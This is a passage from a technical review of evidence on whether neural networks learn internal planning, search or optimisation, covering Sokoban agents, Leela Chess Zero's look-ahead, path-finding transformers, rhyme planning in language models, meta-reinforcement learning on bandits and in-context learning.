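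The evidence is weaker for the ResNet than for the DRC. The introduction to the 2024 paper describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but the appendix on the ResNet reports only probes and no interventions. The ResNet probe also reads 1,024 numbers per square, compared with 192 for the DRC(3,3) probe, so it could more easily combine clues that the network itself never combines. The two networks' F1 scores come from different sets of levels, so they do not show which network's plans are more accurate. It is also unknown whether the ResNet extends and prunes routes as the DRC does, because the 2025 paper analysed only DRC networks.

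Even with these reservations, the ResNet result counts against the idea that a network needs memory to form long plans. State seems to let a network reuse and improve a plan, which may contribute to the DRC's higher scores on medium levels.

### Is this planner an optimiser?

The DRC fits Bush and colleagues' definition of planning quite well. The stricter 2019 definition of an optimiser also requires an explicitly represented objective. The three papers describe the same kind of network in different ways.

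Bush and colleagues believe that the agent applies a learned search procedure to an implicit model of its environment. They suggest that it judges a sequence of actions by whether it forms a feasible route from a box to a target. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in the sense of generating several plans, estimating a value for each and picking the best. They found no value attached to competing plans, and the number of thinking steps a level required did not correlate well with the amount of work it took A*, a standard search algorithm.

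The 2025 paper takes the opposite position, claiming to settle that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". It likens the values in the path channels to a learned value function. Between the two papers, the researchers had found competing routes in the network and the connections that choose between them. This removes one of the earlier objections, since the network does hold alternatives at the same time and discard the weaker ones.

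The explicit objective is harder to find. A high value in a path channel means both that a push is part of the plan and that the push is promising, so the same numbers represent both the plan and its score. These numbers do not include the length of the route, although the agent loses 0.1 points for every step in training. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one. It chose the shorter one when the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter still lacked two. The network normally takes short routes because they tend to join up first, not because it compares their lengths.

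Other observations also fit a rule for connecting boxes to targets better than a calculation of expected reward:

- In levels where Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets, although nobody was there to push. In some of these levels the finished plan later vanished, which they could not explain.
- When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it sometimes kept the longer one.
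- In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

A local rule can still be a search. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, extends every route one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. Shorter routes finish first, so it finds the shortest path without comparing the lengths of complete routes. Most people would call this a search, and the DRC's procedure resembles it in this respect, but the DRC is not guaranteed to find the shortest path.

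The DRC is therefore an internal optimiser in a broad sense, and a much better example than a network that fits a regression line. It builds alternative routes, prunes those that fail and acts on what remains. But on a literal reading of the 2019 definition, the 2025 paper's claim is too strong. The nearest thing to an inner objective is the pattern of where routes start, what blocks them and which one is selected, and most of that is fixed in the weights. The target squares are a partial exception, because the network represents them separately and builds routes towards them wherever they are. Writing a false target into the channels that represent these squares, and checking whether the network builds a route towards it, would show how far one can redirect the planner without retraining it.

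## Do networks without recurrence learn to look ahead?

The Sokoban ResNet seems to plan without memory, but the evidence comes only from probes. Researchers have intervened on the network in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with a hand-written tree search, but the network can also play alone. It makes one pass through 15 transformer layers and gives a probability for each legal move.

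Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. They adjusted it to take only the current position as input, so it carries nothing over from one move to the next. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

### Finding a future move inside a chess network

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where rules of thumb would give the wrong move. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, information about h4 should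 affect whether it chooses g6.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes this possible to test. The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed board.

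In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move ends, averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

Each layer of the network has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares in parallel. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Cutting that connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.

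Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece could do once it reached that square. A probe also identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

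This is good evidence of look-ahead, but for a selected kind of position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects are weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

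### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on an untrained network, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

The head in layer 12 also carries information back from these later moves. Whether it does so depends on how the squares in the line relate to one another, not on how many moves ahead they are. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances. But other types of position depend on other heads, and the network handles lines that end in checkmate differently from other lines. Overall, this looks more like a collection of specialised look-ahead mechanisms than one general search procedure.

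To test whether the network compares alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines, which the network was almost equally likely to start. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This would be expected if the network evaluates a first move partly by the moves that follow. Cruz concedes that sophisticated pattern matching could also explain the results. Even if the network does compare two short lines, that is much less than searching a large tree.

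Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move it would choose if the computation stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Patching and probes showed that the look-ahead still worked in these positions.

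The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A learned preference for safe play had apparently overridden the result of the look-ahead, so the network uses both look-ahead and heuristics to choose its moves.

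Leela was also trained differently from the Sokoban agents, which learned from reward alone. It learns to reproduce the move preferences of a tree search, so its training directly rewards anticipating what a search would find. Leela shows that a network without recurrence can learn to look ahead, but it may be a poor guide to how often networks do so under other kinds of training.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

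Chess is too complicated for researchers to recover a network's whole procedure for playing it. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, came much closer with a small transformer that finds paths in trees, which has six layers and 1.2 million weights. Its input is a shuffled list of the links in a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and its output is the path from the root to the goal. It gave the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

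Suppose that the root R has two children, A and X, and that the path to the goal G is R → A → B → C → G. The network has to choose A over X, and it does so by working backwards:

1. The first layer attaches the start of each link to its end, so the activations for G also contain C, those for C contain B, and so on. It also copies G to the last position in the input, where the network will produce its answer.
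2. The second layer looks up G and retrieves C.
3. The third layer retrieves B, and the fourth retrieves A.
4. The fifth layer retrieves R. The node just below R on this route is A, so A is the next step.

The first layer only prepares the links, so a network with *L* layers can climb *L* − 1 links this way. This network has six layers, so it can climb five. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. Performance barely changed on paths of up to five links.

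The network can handle longer paths by working on several parts of the path at the same time. It uses positions that hold no useful information, such as commas, as working memory. Suppose the path is R → A → B → C → D → E → F → G. After four layers, the last position has traced the path back from G to D. If a comma's position has meanwhile traced it back from D to A, the next layer can join the two pieces. Overwriting these positions made no difference on paths of up to four links and very little at five, but it had a large effect on longer paths.

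If the path is too long for either search method, the network relies partly on a heuristic, favouring children that have children of their own. This is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, since a node without children can't lead to it.

### Doubling the distance with every layer

Saparov and colleagues found a faster method in transformers trained on more general graphs, with one-way links that never form a loop (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024). Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them. It learned the maze shortcut described earlier. For every node, it stored the set of nodes within reach, and it merged these sets in each layer.

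In the first example above, after one layer, A's set contains B, B's contains C, and C's contains G. The second layer adds B's set to A's, which then contains B and C. The third layer adds C's set, which includes G. The network can then choose A over X because A's set contains the goal.

The table shows how many links each method can cover if the first layer finds only immediate neighbours. The last column gives the number if every merge is as large as possible.

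| Layers | Climbing one link per layer | Doubling with every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 |
| 8 | 7 | 128 |

A six-layer network trained by Saparov and colleagues almost perfectly solved problems that required looking up to 20 steps ahead. If it had followed one link per layer from a single starting point, it could have looked only six steps ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes mathematically the same kind of doubling in path length, in which two stored routes that meet at a middle node are joined into a longer one.

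Trained networks do not use this method's full capacity. Many of the merges Saparov and colleagues observed were smaller than they could have been. A network trained on problems of up to 12 steps could also solve those with 13 or 14 steps, but not longer ones. Searching further would not have improved its performance on the training examples.

These procedures consider every branch, so they are closer to search than a chess network that follows one line. Their search criterion is also easy to change, because the goal is part of the input. But they only establish whether a route exists, whereas a full optimiser in the 2019 sense would rank routes by quality.

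### Why training often fails to find the search

Saparov and colleagues found that a network learned to search reliably only when training problems of every length were equally common and shortcuts didn't work. In ordinary random graphs, most goals are only one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did badly on more distant goals, even those only five steps away.

Even with good training data, the share of eight-layer training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger did not reliably help. Letting them write down intermediate steps reduced the number of layers they needed, but it did not reliably solve the problem with larger graphs either. Saparov and colleagues suggest that looped transformers, or training that moves from easy problems to hard ones, might do better.

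Networks can also learn to answer questions about paths without following any, so high accuracy on a path-finding task doesn't prove that a network searches. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports almost perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on sets of disconnected chains. The paper suggests that the network assigns each node of a grid a position in a simple space and can use these positions to infer which nodes are connected. For example, if all the links in a grid lead right or down, comparing the coordinates of two nodes is enough to tell whether one can be reached from the other.

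*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) separates what a network can carry out from what it can learn through training. It uses star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal, without writing any intermediate steps. Each model trained on branches of only one length, so it couldn't learn the short cases first and build on them.

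Under these conditions, a small eight-layer transformer learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four, and extra layers did not help. Eight layers would be enough for seven steps of the climbing method, so the limit came from training rather than the architecture. The language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. These figures use a generous standard, since a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

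Language models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps performed at chance, but the best models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps. The layers could evidently run the longer search, but gradient descent found it only through training on shorter problems. This agrees with the earlier concern that training may not reach an optimiser that brings no benefit until it is complete. On problems longer than a model could handle, most of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, as if it had worked back from the goal and stopped too soon.

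### Planning a rhyme

Ordinary language models provide evidence from outside games and puzzles. In 2025, Anthropic examined how its Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word, taking little account of the rhyme until the end of the line.

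Their detailed account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on the inner workings of neural networks, describes features for "rabbit" that are already active at the line break. A feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a recognisable idea. The "rabbit" features also affect the words between the line break and the rhyme, such as the comparison that begins with "like". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote towards another rhyme, "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

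*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the final word early, from backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to it. A model could do the first without the second, for example by representing "rabbit" at the line break but writing the middle of the line as it would have anyway.

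*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found roughly this in the Qwen-3 models. In the larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion weights, changing the rhyme features changed the final word. The researchers then kept the middle of the line that the model had written with the features changed, but undid the change itself. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so the middle of the line had not committed them to the new word. This figure is inflated because the paper selected examples in which the models had rhymed successfully, but the paper still concludes that there is little strong backward planning.

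*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that a model uses from information that is merely present. It calls a place in the model a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the activations there with those from a different rhyme redirects the output. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations before its first output word contain about later activations. The amount was comparatively large in path-finding tasks, but this is only a correlation.

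The rhyme experiments are evidence of a learned goal but not of an internal optimiser, because they don't show the model comparing alternatives. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning if it represents a future word early and this influences the words that lead up to it, so a model can meet the definition without considering any other word. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available, but the first line could have activated both simply because they rhyme with "grab it". To show search, researchers would need evidence that the model evaluates how well each word would complete the line and chooses on that basis.

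They are also not a clean test of planning without state. The model forms the rhyme in one pass at the line break, but attention lets it read the activations stored there as it writes the next line. The plan therefore persists from word to word, much as the recurrent Sokoban player's plan persists from move to move, whereas the chess network has no comparable way to carry a plan forward.

### What layers can and cannot replace

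A stack of layers can replace recurrence for a short search. The tree-climbing network repeats nearly the same operation from layer to layer, although each layer has its own weights, and merging lets a few layers cover a long path. None of these studies trained a matching recurrent network, so they do not show whether recurrence would have made the search easier to learn.

A fixed stack of layers can't spend more steps on a harder case. Leela's network uses the same 15 layers for an obvious recapture as for a long forced checkmate. The full engine overcomes this limit with an external tree search that runs the network on many future positions. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the engine enough of this search, it recovered the winning moves that the network alone had discarded. Writing out steps has a similar effect. After Xu and colleagues taught their models to write out the route back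 from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems within 20 training updates.

A network without state also has to restart its search at every move. This often matters less than one might expect, because acting shortens the remaining problem. Once White has sacrificed the knight and Black has captured it, checkmate is only one move away. Restarting matters most at the first decision, when the whole line still lies ahead and a wrong move may be irreversible. The recurrent Sokoban player paces at this stage to gain time, but pacing would not help a network without state.

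## Does more memory lead a network to learn a learning algorithm?

The Sokoban and chess networks see the whole board, so memory can only help them continue a computation. In many other tasks, a network has to act to discover a fact it needs, and then remember it. In 2016, two groups used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on many related tasks of this kind. The trained networks could learn new tasks within an episode, even with frozen weights.

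### Two learning processes in one network

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM on a family of similar tasks. At the start of each episode, they drew a new task from the family and cleared the network's state. At each step, the network received its previous action and the reward that followed. Gradient descent slowly adjusted the weights over thousands of episodes to increase the total reward. A faster learning process takes place within each episode, as rewards change the network's activations, which then change its choices.

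*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a similar method, but kept the network's state through several episodes of the same task and cleared it only when the task changed. In a maze, for example, the network can use one episode to find the target and the next to go straight there. This resembles the architecture that Hubinger and colleagues later called hypothetical. But Duan and colleagues trained the network on its total reward over the series, so training treated the series as one long episode.

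The slow (outer) learning process trains the same recurrent network that carries out the fast (inner) one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats the division between inner and outer stages as theoretical.

### A slot machine with two arms

The simplest test is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. Wang and colleagues drew new probabilities for every episode and gave the network 100 pulls. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the weights and tested the network on new machines. Averaged over the best five of 100 training configurations, the network lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the better one, and UCB favours arms it has rarely tried. The network did slightly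 worse than the Gittins index, a method for computing the optimal strategy.

To play optimally, an agent needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm. If every payout probability is equally likely at the start, the best estimate for an arm is

(wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)

An arm that has paid out 6 times in 10 pulls therefore has an estimate of 7/12, or about 58%, and an untried arm has an estimate of 50%.

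A network that lost its state after every pull would still receive its last action and reward as inputs, so it could stay with an arm that had just paid and switch after a loss. If the arms pay 80% and 40% of the time, a network following this rule ends up choosing the better arm on three quarters of its pulls and winning 70% of the time. Choosing at random wins 60% of the time, while an agent that keeps count of each arm's wins and losses approaches 80%. The rule does no better on the hundredth pull than on the tenth, because the network can't accumulate evidence.

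Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment closest to this thought experiment in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They replaced the recurrent network with feedforward networks that received only a fixed window of recent time steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. In some tasks, a window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance, as expected if a model can process its history again instead of carrying state. In other tasks, performance levelled off as the window grew.

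Memory is useless here without feedback. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the inputs, the network performed at chance level.

Some of the learned strategies also need less memory than they appear to. In another experiment, one of ten arms paid 5 and the others paid 1. An eleventh arm paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm paid 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the best one for the remaining four pulls. This earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the ten arms in turn until one pays 5. The network could do this without any stored state because it received the pull number, its last action and its last reward as inputs. It could start with arm eleven, use the reward to choose the second arm, and then repeat its last action.

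### Are memory, reinforcement learning and related tasks enough?

Botvinick's group at DeepMind, which carried out the Wang experiments, is associated with the claim that a network with memory will learn a learning algorithm if it is trained with reinforcement learning on a range of related tasks. Wang and colleagues expected the learned algorithm to outperform the original reinforcement learning algorithm only "under the right circumstances".

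*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists four conditions for learned optimization: observations related to reward, observations related to the agent's past actions, memory that persists, and a distribution of tasks. It argues that ordinary reinforcement learning usually meets all four. Even a single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions. An agent without internal memory may be able to store information in its environment, although this is harder to learn because gradients can't pass through the environment.

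Such broad conditions make it easier to argue that almost every agent learns a learning algorithm, but they also make the conclusion less informative. If a maze's walls never change, for example, a policy can solve it from any starting position by responding to the agent's current location, without learning anything about the maze during an episode. The essay acknowledges that its argument blurs the boundary between learning a task and adapting within one.

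The experiments also show that training may fail to find a good learning algorithm even when all the conditions hold. Duan and colleagues measured the total reward on machines with different numbers of arms:

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
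| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network matched the Gittins index on the smaller problems but scored well below it on the largest. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate the index's choices, and it reached the same score as the index. The network therefore had enough memory for the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it.

The results were similar in randomly generated tasks with ten situations and five actions, in which an action also affects which situation comes next. When the network had 10 episodes to learn a task, it earned a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. With 100 episodes, it fell behind the best hand-designed method, scoring 1,913.7 to that method's 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that longer tasks are harder for the slow learning process.

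### Adapting without searching

Even when training succeeds, the network may not be searching. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* called the bandit result extremely basic reinforcement learning theory. If an agent can't see which arm is better, a good policy has to depend on what has happened so far. Any network that scores well on new bandits must therefore adapt, so the experiment shows only that training can produce such a network.

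This reply is right about what the behaviour shows. Take an agent with two pulls left. It has pulled arm A so often that it knows A pays half the time, and it has never tried arm B. Both arms have an estimate of 50%. Pulling A twice would earn 1 on average. If the agent tries B first, it expects ½ from that pull. After a win, B's estimate rises to ⅔ and the agent should pull B again. After a loss, B's estimate falls to ⅓ and the agent should go back to A. The expected total is

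½ + ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ ≈ 1.08

An agent could work this out at run time by search, following each possible outcome and comparing the totals. Another agent could have learned the rule "if the estimates are equal, pull the arm you have tried less". Both would make the same choice here, but only the first compares alternatives.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing for search with a two-step task from neuroscience. The agent first chooses between two actions, one of which usually leads to room 1 and the other to room 2. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better room changes from episode to episode. Suppose the agent chooses the action that usually leads to room 2, ends up in room 1 by chance and receives a reward. The trained network then switched to the action that usually leads to room 1, as an agent would if it took into account where each action usually leads.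 An agent that only repeated rewarded actions would have chosen the same action again.

Neuroscientists usually treat this pattern as a sign of planning with an internal model, but Wang and colleagues warn that other interpretations are possible. A simple rule would be enough to produce the pattern here. The links between actions and rooms were the same in every episode, so training could have built them into the rule "if room 1 seems better, choose the first action". The network would only need to remember which room seemed better.

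It is also unclear whether the network has an inner objective. The network receives the reward as an input and has learned to repeat choices that make this input high, so it can adapt to whichever arm or room gives reward in a new episode. But a rule that updates preferences after a reward can do this without separately calculating how good each plan would be.

Conjecture's essay accepts that learning within an episode isn't dangerous in itself and asks whether it will lead to planning. Its main theoretical argument starts from a formula for the choice that training encourages. If *ψ* stands for the hidden facts of the current task and *h* for the history so far, the probability of choosing action *a* is

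P(*a* | *h*) = ∫ P(*a* | *ψ*, *h*) P(*ψ* | *h*) d*ψ*

The formula weights the best action in each possible version of the task by how likely that version is. If the evidence gives arm A a 70% chance of being the better one, the agent chooses A 70% of the time. A large agent might approximate the formula by imagining a few likely versions and predicting the consequences of its actions in each, which would resemble planning.

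The essay concedes that an agent might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole formula at once. This matters a lot because the formula describes which choices training encourages, but not how the network makes them. Taken literally, the formula also describes Thompson sampling, which doesn't maximise reward. Wang and colleagues' network did better than Thompson sampling on the two-armed bandit.

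### A summary of the evidence or an unfinished optimisation?

Mikulik and colleagues examined the internal state of LSTMs they had trained on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for researchers to calculate the optimal behaviour. An agent that behaves this way is called Bayes-optimal because it optimally combines what it knows about the family of tasks with the evidence from the current one. Over 20 steps, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents.

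The researchers then gave both kinds of agent the same observations and trained another network to translate between their states. A Bayes-optimal agent stores only the quantities it needs, such as the number of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. When the researchers translated an LSTM's state into these quantities, the optimal agent produced nearly the same output as the LSTM. Translation in the opposite direction was less reliable, probably because the LSTM's state contains unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states.

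The states are weaker evidence in the bandit tasks, because those of untrained networks often translated about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random recurrent network sends almost every history to a different state, so a translator can recover the counts even though the network has never learned to use them. The match in behaviour is better evidence that training taught the network to use this information.

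The agent's counts of wins and losses summarise past pulls and don't store a partly finished search. Updating them only takes adding one after each pull. Choosing the next pull is harder, because the best choice depends on how later pulls might turn out. Mikulik and colleagues' optimal agent handles this by looking up precomputed values. The LSTM could have learned something similar during training, so that it doesn't need to look ahead when it runs. Before the last of 20 pulls, there are about 275 billion possible histories, but only 8,855 combinations of counts can arise across all 20 choices. Reducing histories to counts makes it easier to work out good responses in advance, so memory in this case helps heuristics as much as it helps search.

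For some tasks, the difference between summarising and optimising largely disappears. Suppose a network is estimating an unknown average. It starts with an estimate of 0, which it weights as one observation, and then observes 4 and 5. Its estimate moves to 2 and then to 3. One can describe the second change as updating a running average, (0 + 4 + 5)/3, or as taking a gradient step on the squared error, 2 + ⅓ × (5 − 2). The stored numbers and the calculation are the same either way, so it makes little sense to ask which the network is "really" doing.

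The difference matters more when the evidence has no compact summary and the network has to improve an approximate answer over several steps. Thinking steps could test for this, because they should improve the network's answers if its state holds an unfinished optimisation but not if it holds only a summary. The networks in Mikulik and colleagues' study were already close to optimal after one update per observation, so they had little room to improve.

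### What happens when the learner needs more memory

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) studies learning algorithms that need to store much more than a few counts. Its tasks involve classifying images, so the network learns from correct answers instead of rewards. This shows that a network can learn how to learn without reinforcement learning.

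Kirsch and colleagues created millions of tasks from standard image collections such as MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels with its own random linear transformation and shuffled the ten labels, so in one task every 7 might be labelled 3. The network saw up to 100 images in sequence and classified each one before receiving the correct label. They counted a network as having learned a learning algorithm if its accuracy improved with more examples, including on tasks and image collections not used in training.

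A feedforward network that saw only one image at a time had to memorise the tasks, and the number it could fit grew in proportion to its size. A transformer that saw the whole sequence behaved differently depending on the number of training tasks:

- With few tasks, it memorised them all. It performed well from the first image and did not improve during the sequence.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it was facing. Its accuracy rose during the sequence, but only on tasks from training.
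- With at least 8,192 tasks, it learned a method that also worked on new tasks. After training on MNIST, it could learn to classify pictures of clothes from a separate collection.

The change from memorising to learning generally was abrupt. Near the boundary, at about 6,000 tasks in one experiment, training runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up doing one or the other, with almost none in between. This fits the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which more varied tasks favour doing more of the work at run time.

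But more variety also made training harder. The transformer often made almost no progress for tens of thousands of steps before suddenly improving, and the delay grew with the number of tasks. Some runs with very many tasks were still stuck after 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues eliminated the delay by using the same labels for part of each training batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. As with the path-finding networks, an easy version of the problem helped gradient descent reach the general method.

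The table shows how accurately several methods classified the hundredth image of a new task after seeing 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | Digits (MNIST) | Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Colour photographs (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% |
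| Ordinary gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |

VSML consists of many small LSTMs that share the same weights. It did better than the transformer, so recurrence cannot explain the ordinary LSTM's weaker performance. Kirsch and colleagues proposed that performance depends instead on the size of the state, the amount of stored information that can affect the next prediction.

An LSTM's state has a fixed size, while a transformer's state grows with every example. Ignoring constant factors, the size of the transformer's state is the number of layers times the sequence length times the size of the vectors that attention compares. With the transformer's default settings, that is 4 × 100 × 32 = 12,800 numbers, compared with 256 units for the LSTM in the table.

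The researchers varied the state size in several architectures to separate its effect from that of the number of weights. One was an LSTM whose memory is a square grid of numbers instead of a list, so a 64-by-64 grid holds 4,096 numbers. Another was a version of VSML without its usual symmetries. Architectures with the same state size learned about equally well, even when their numbers of weights differed greatly. State size predicted performance much better than the number of weights did.

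This is the most direct evidence that memory affects whether a network learns a learning algorithm, but it has limits. Larger LSTMs were harder to train, so part of their disadvantage may come from gradient descent rather than a lack of memory. The default transformer was tiny by current standards, with four layers, and most experiments used only 100 examples. The results therefore don't show that state size still matters more than the number of weights in a large language model, which can also use knowledge from its training data.

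The results also don't show that the extra memory holds an optimisation process. A network could store all the labelled images it has seen and give each new image the label of the most similar one. This method, called nearest neighbour, needs a large memory, improves with more examples and works on unfamiliar image collections, but it doesn't fit a model or refine a solution step by step. Kirsch and colleagues identified learning algorithms by how accuracy changed with more examples, so nearest neighbour would also qualify as a learning algorithm under their test.

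The comparison also separates memory from sequential steps more cleanly than the Sokoban experiments could. By the hundredth image, the LSTM has updated its state 100 times in sequence, while the transformer passes information through only four layers, yet the transformer learns far better. For this kind of task, room to store examples seems to matter more than many sequential steps, although the LSTM's training difficulties make the comparison imperfect. Memory may help these networks by giving them more evidence to use rather than by storing partial results.

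## Does repeating the same layers lead a network to learn gradient descent?

In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, memory seemed to help mainly by giving a network more examples to use. Linear regression makes it easier to study sequential steps separately from memory. A transformer has access to all the examples at every layer, so it only has to find the rule that fits them. Gradient descent finds the rule by repeating one simple calculation, and a looped transformer repeats one block of layers. If repetition favours internal optimisation, the effect should be easy to find in this setting.

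### How a layer passes its result to the next

The earlier toy case had two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the query 3. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moved the weight *w* from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. One attention layer could take the first step without computing *w*. A second layer can take the next step only if the first has passed on its result.

Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, explains where the result goes, building on a proof by Ahn and colleagues. Changing the weight has the same effect on the errors as changing the labels. After the first step *w* is 1, which predicts 1 for the first example and 2 for the second. The layer subtracts these predictions from the labels 2 and 4, leaving 1 and 2. The next layer treats these remainders as its labels and takes a fresh step from zero. At a position with input *x*, each layer computes

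new label = old label − 0.1 × *x* × (*y*₁*x*₁ + *y*₂*x*₂)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs of the two examples and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are their current labels. The query starts with the label 0 and does not contribute to the sum. Its entry ends up as the prediction with a minus sign, which the network removes at the end.

| Layers or rounds | *w* (never stored) | Label left for 1 → 2 | Label left for 2 → 4 | Prediction for the query |
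|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 5.994 |

Every step of gradient descent uses the same formula, so a looped layer or a stack of separate layers can do the whole calculation, and the number of steps determines the accuracy. The match with gradient descent is exact only for linear attention, which omits the softmax. Ordinary attention uses the softmax to turn its scores into proportions that add up to one.

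### Why one step is rarely enough

In the toy case, a step size of 0.2 would have reached *w* = 2 in one step. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − (5 × step size), where 5 is the sum of the squared inputs (1 + 4). A step size of 0.2 makes this factor zero.

A network can't choose its step size this way, because training fixes its weights before it sees the examples. If it has learned a step size of 0.2 and the prompt's inputs are 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 2, one step leaves 60% of the error. With inputs of 2 and 2, whose squares add up to 8, one step overshoots and also leaves 60%. Five steps reduce the error to about 8% in both cases. Repetition therefore compensates for a step size that suits the average prompt better than the current one.

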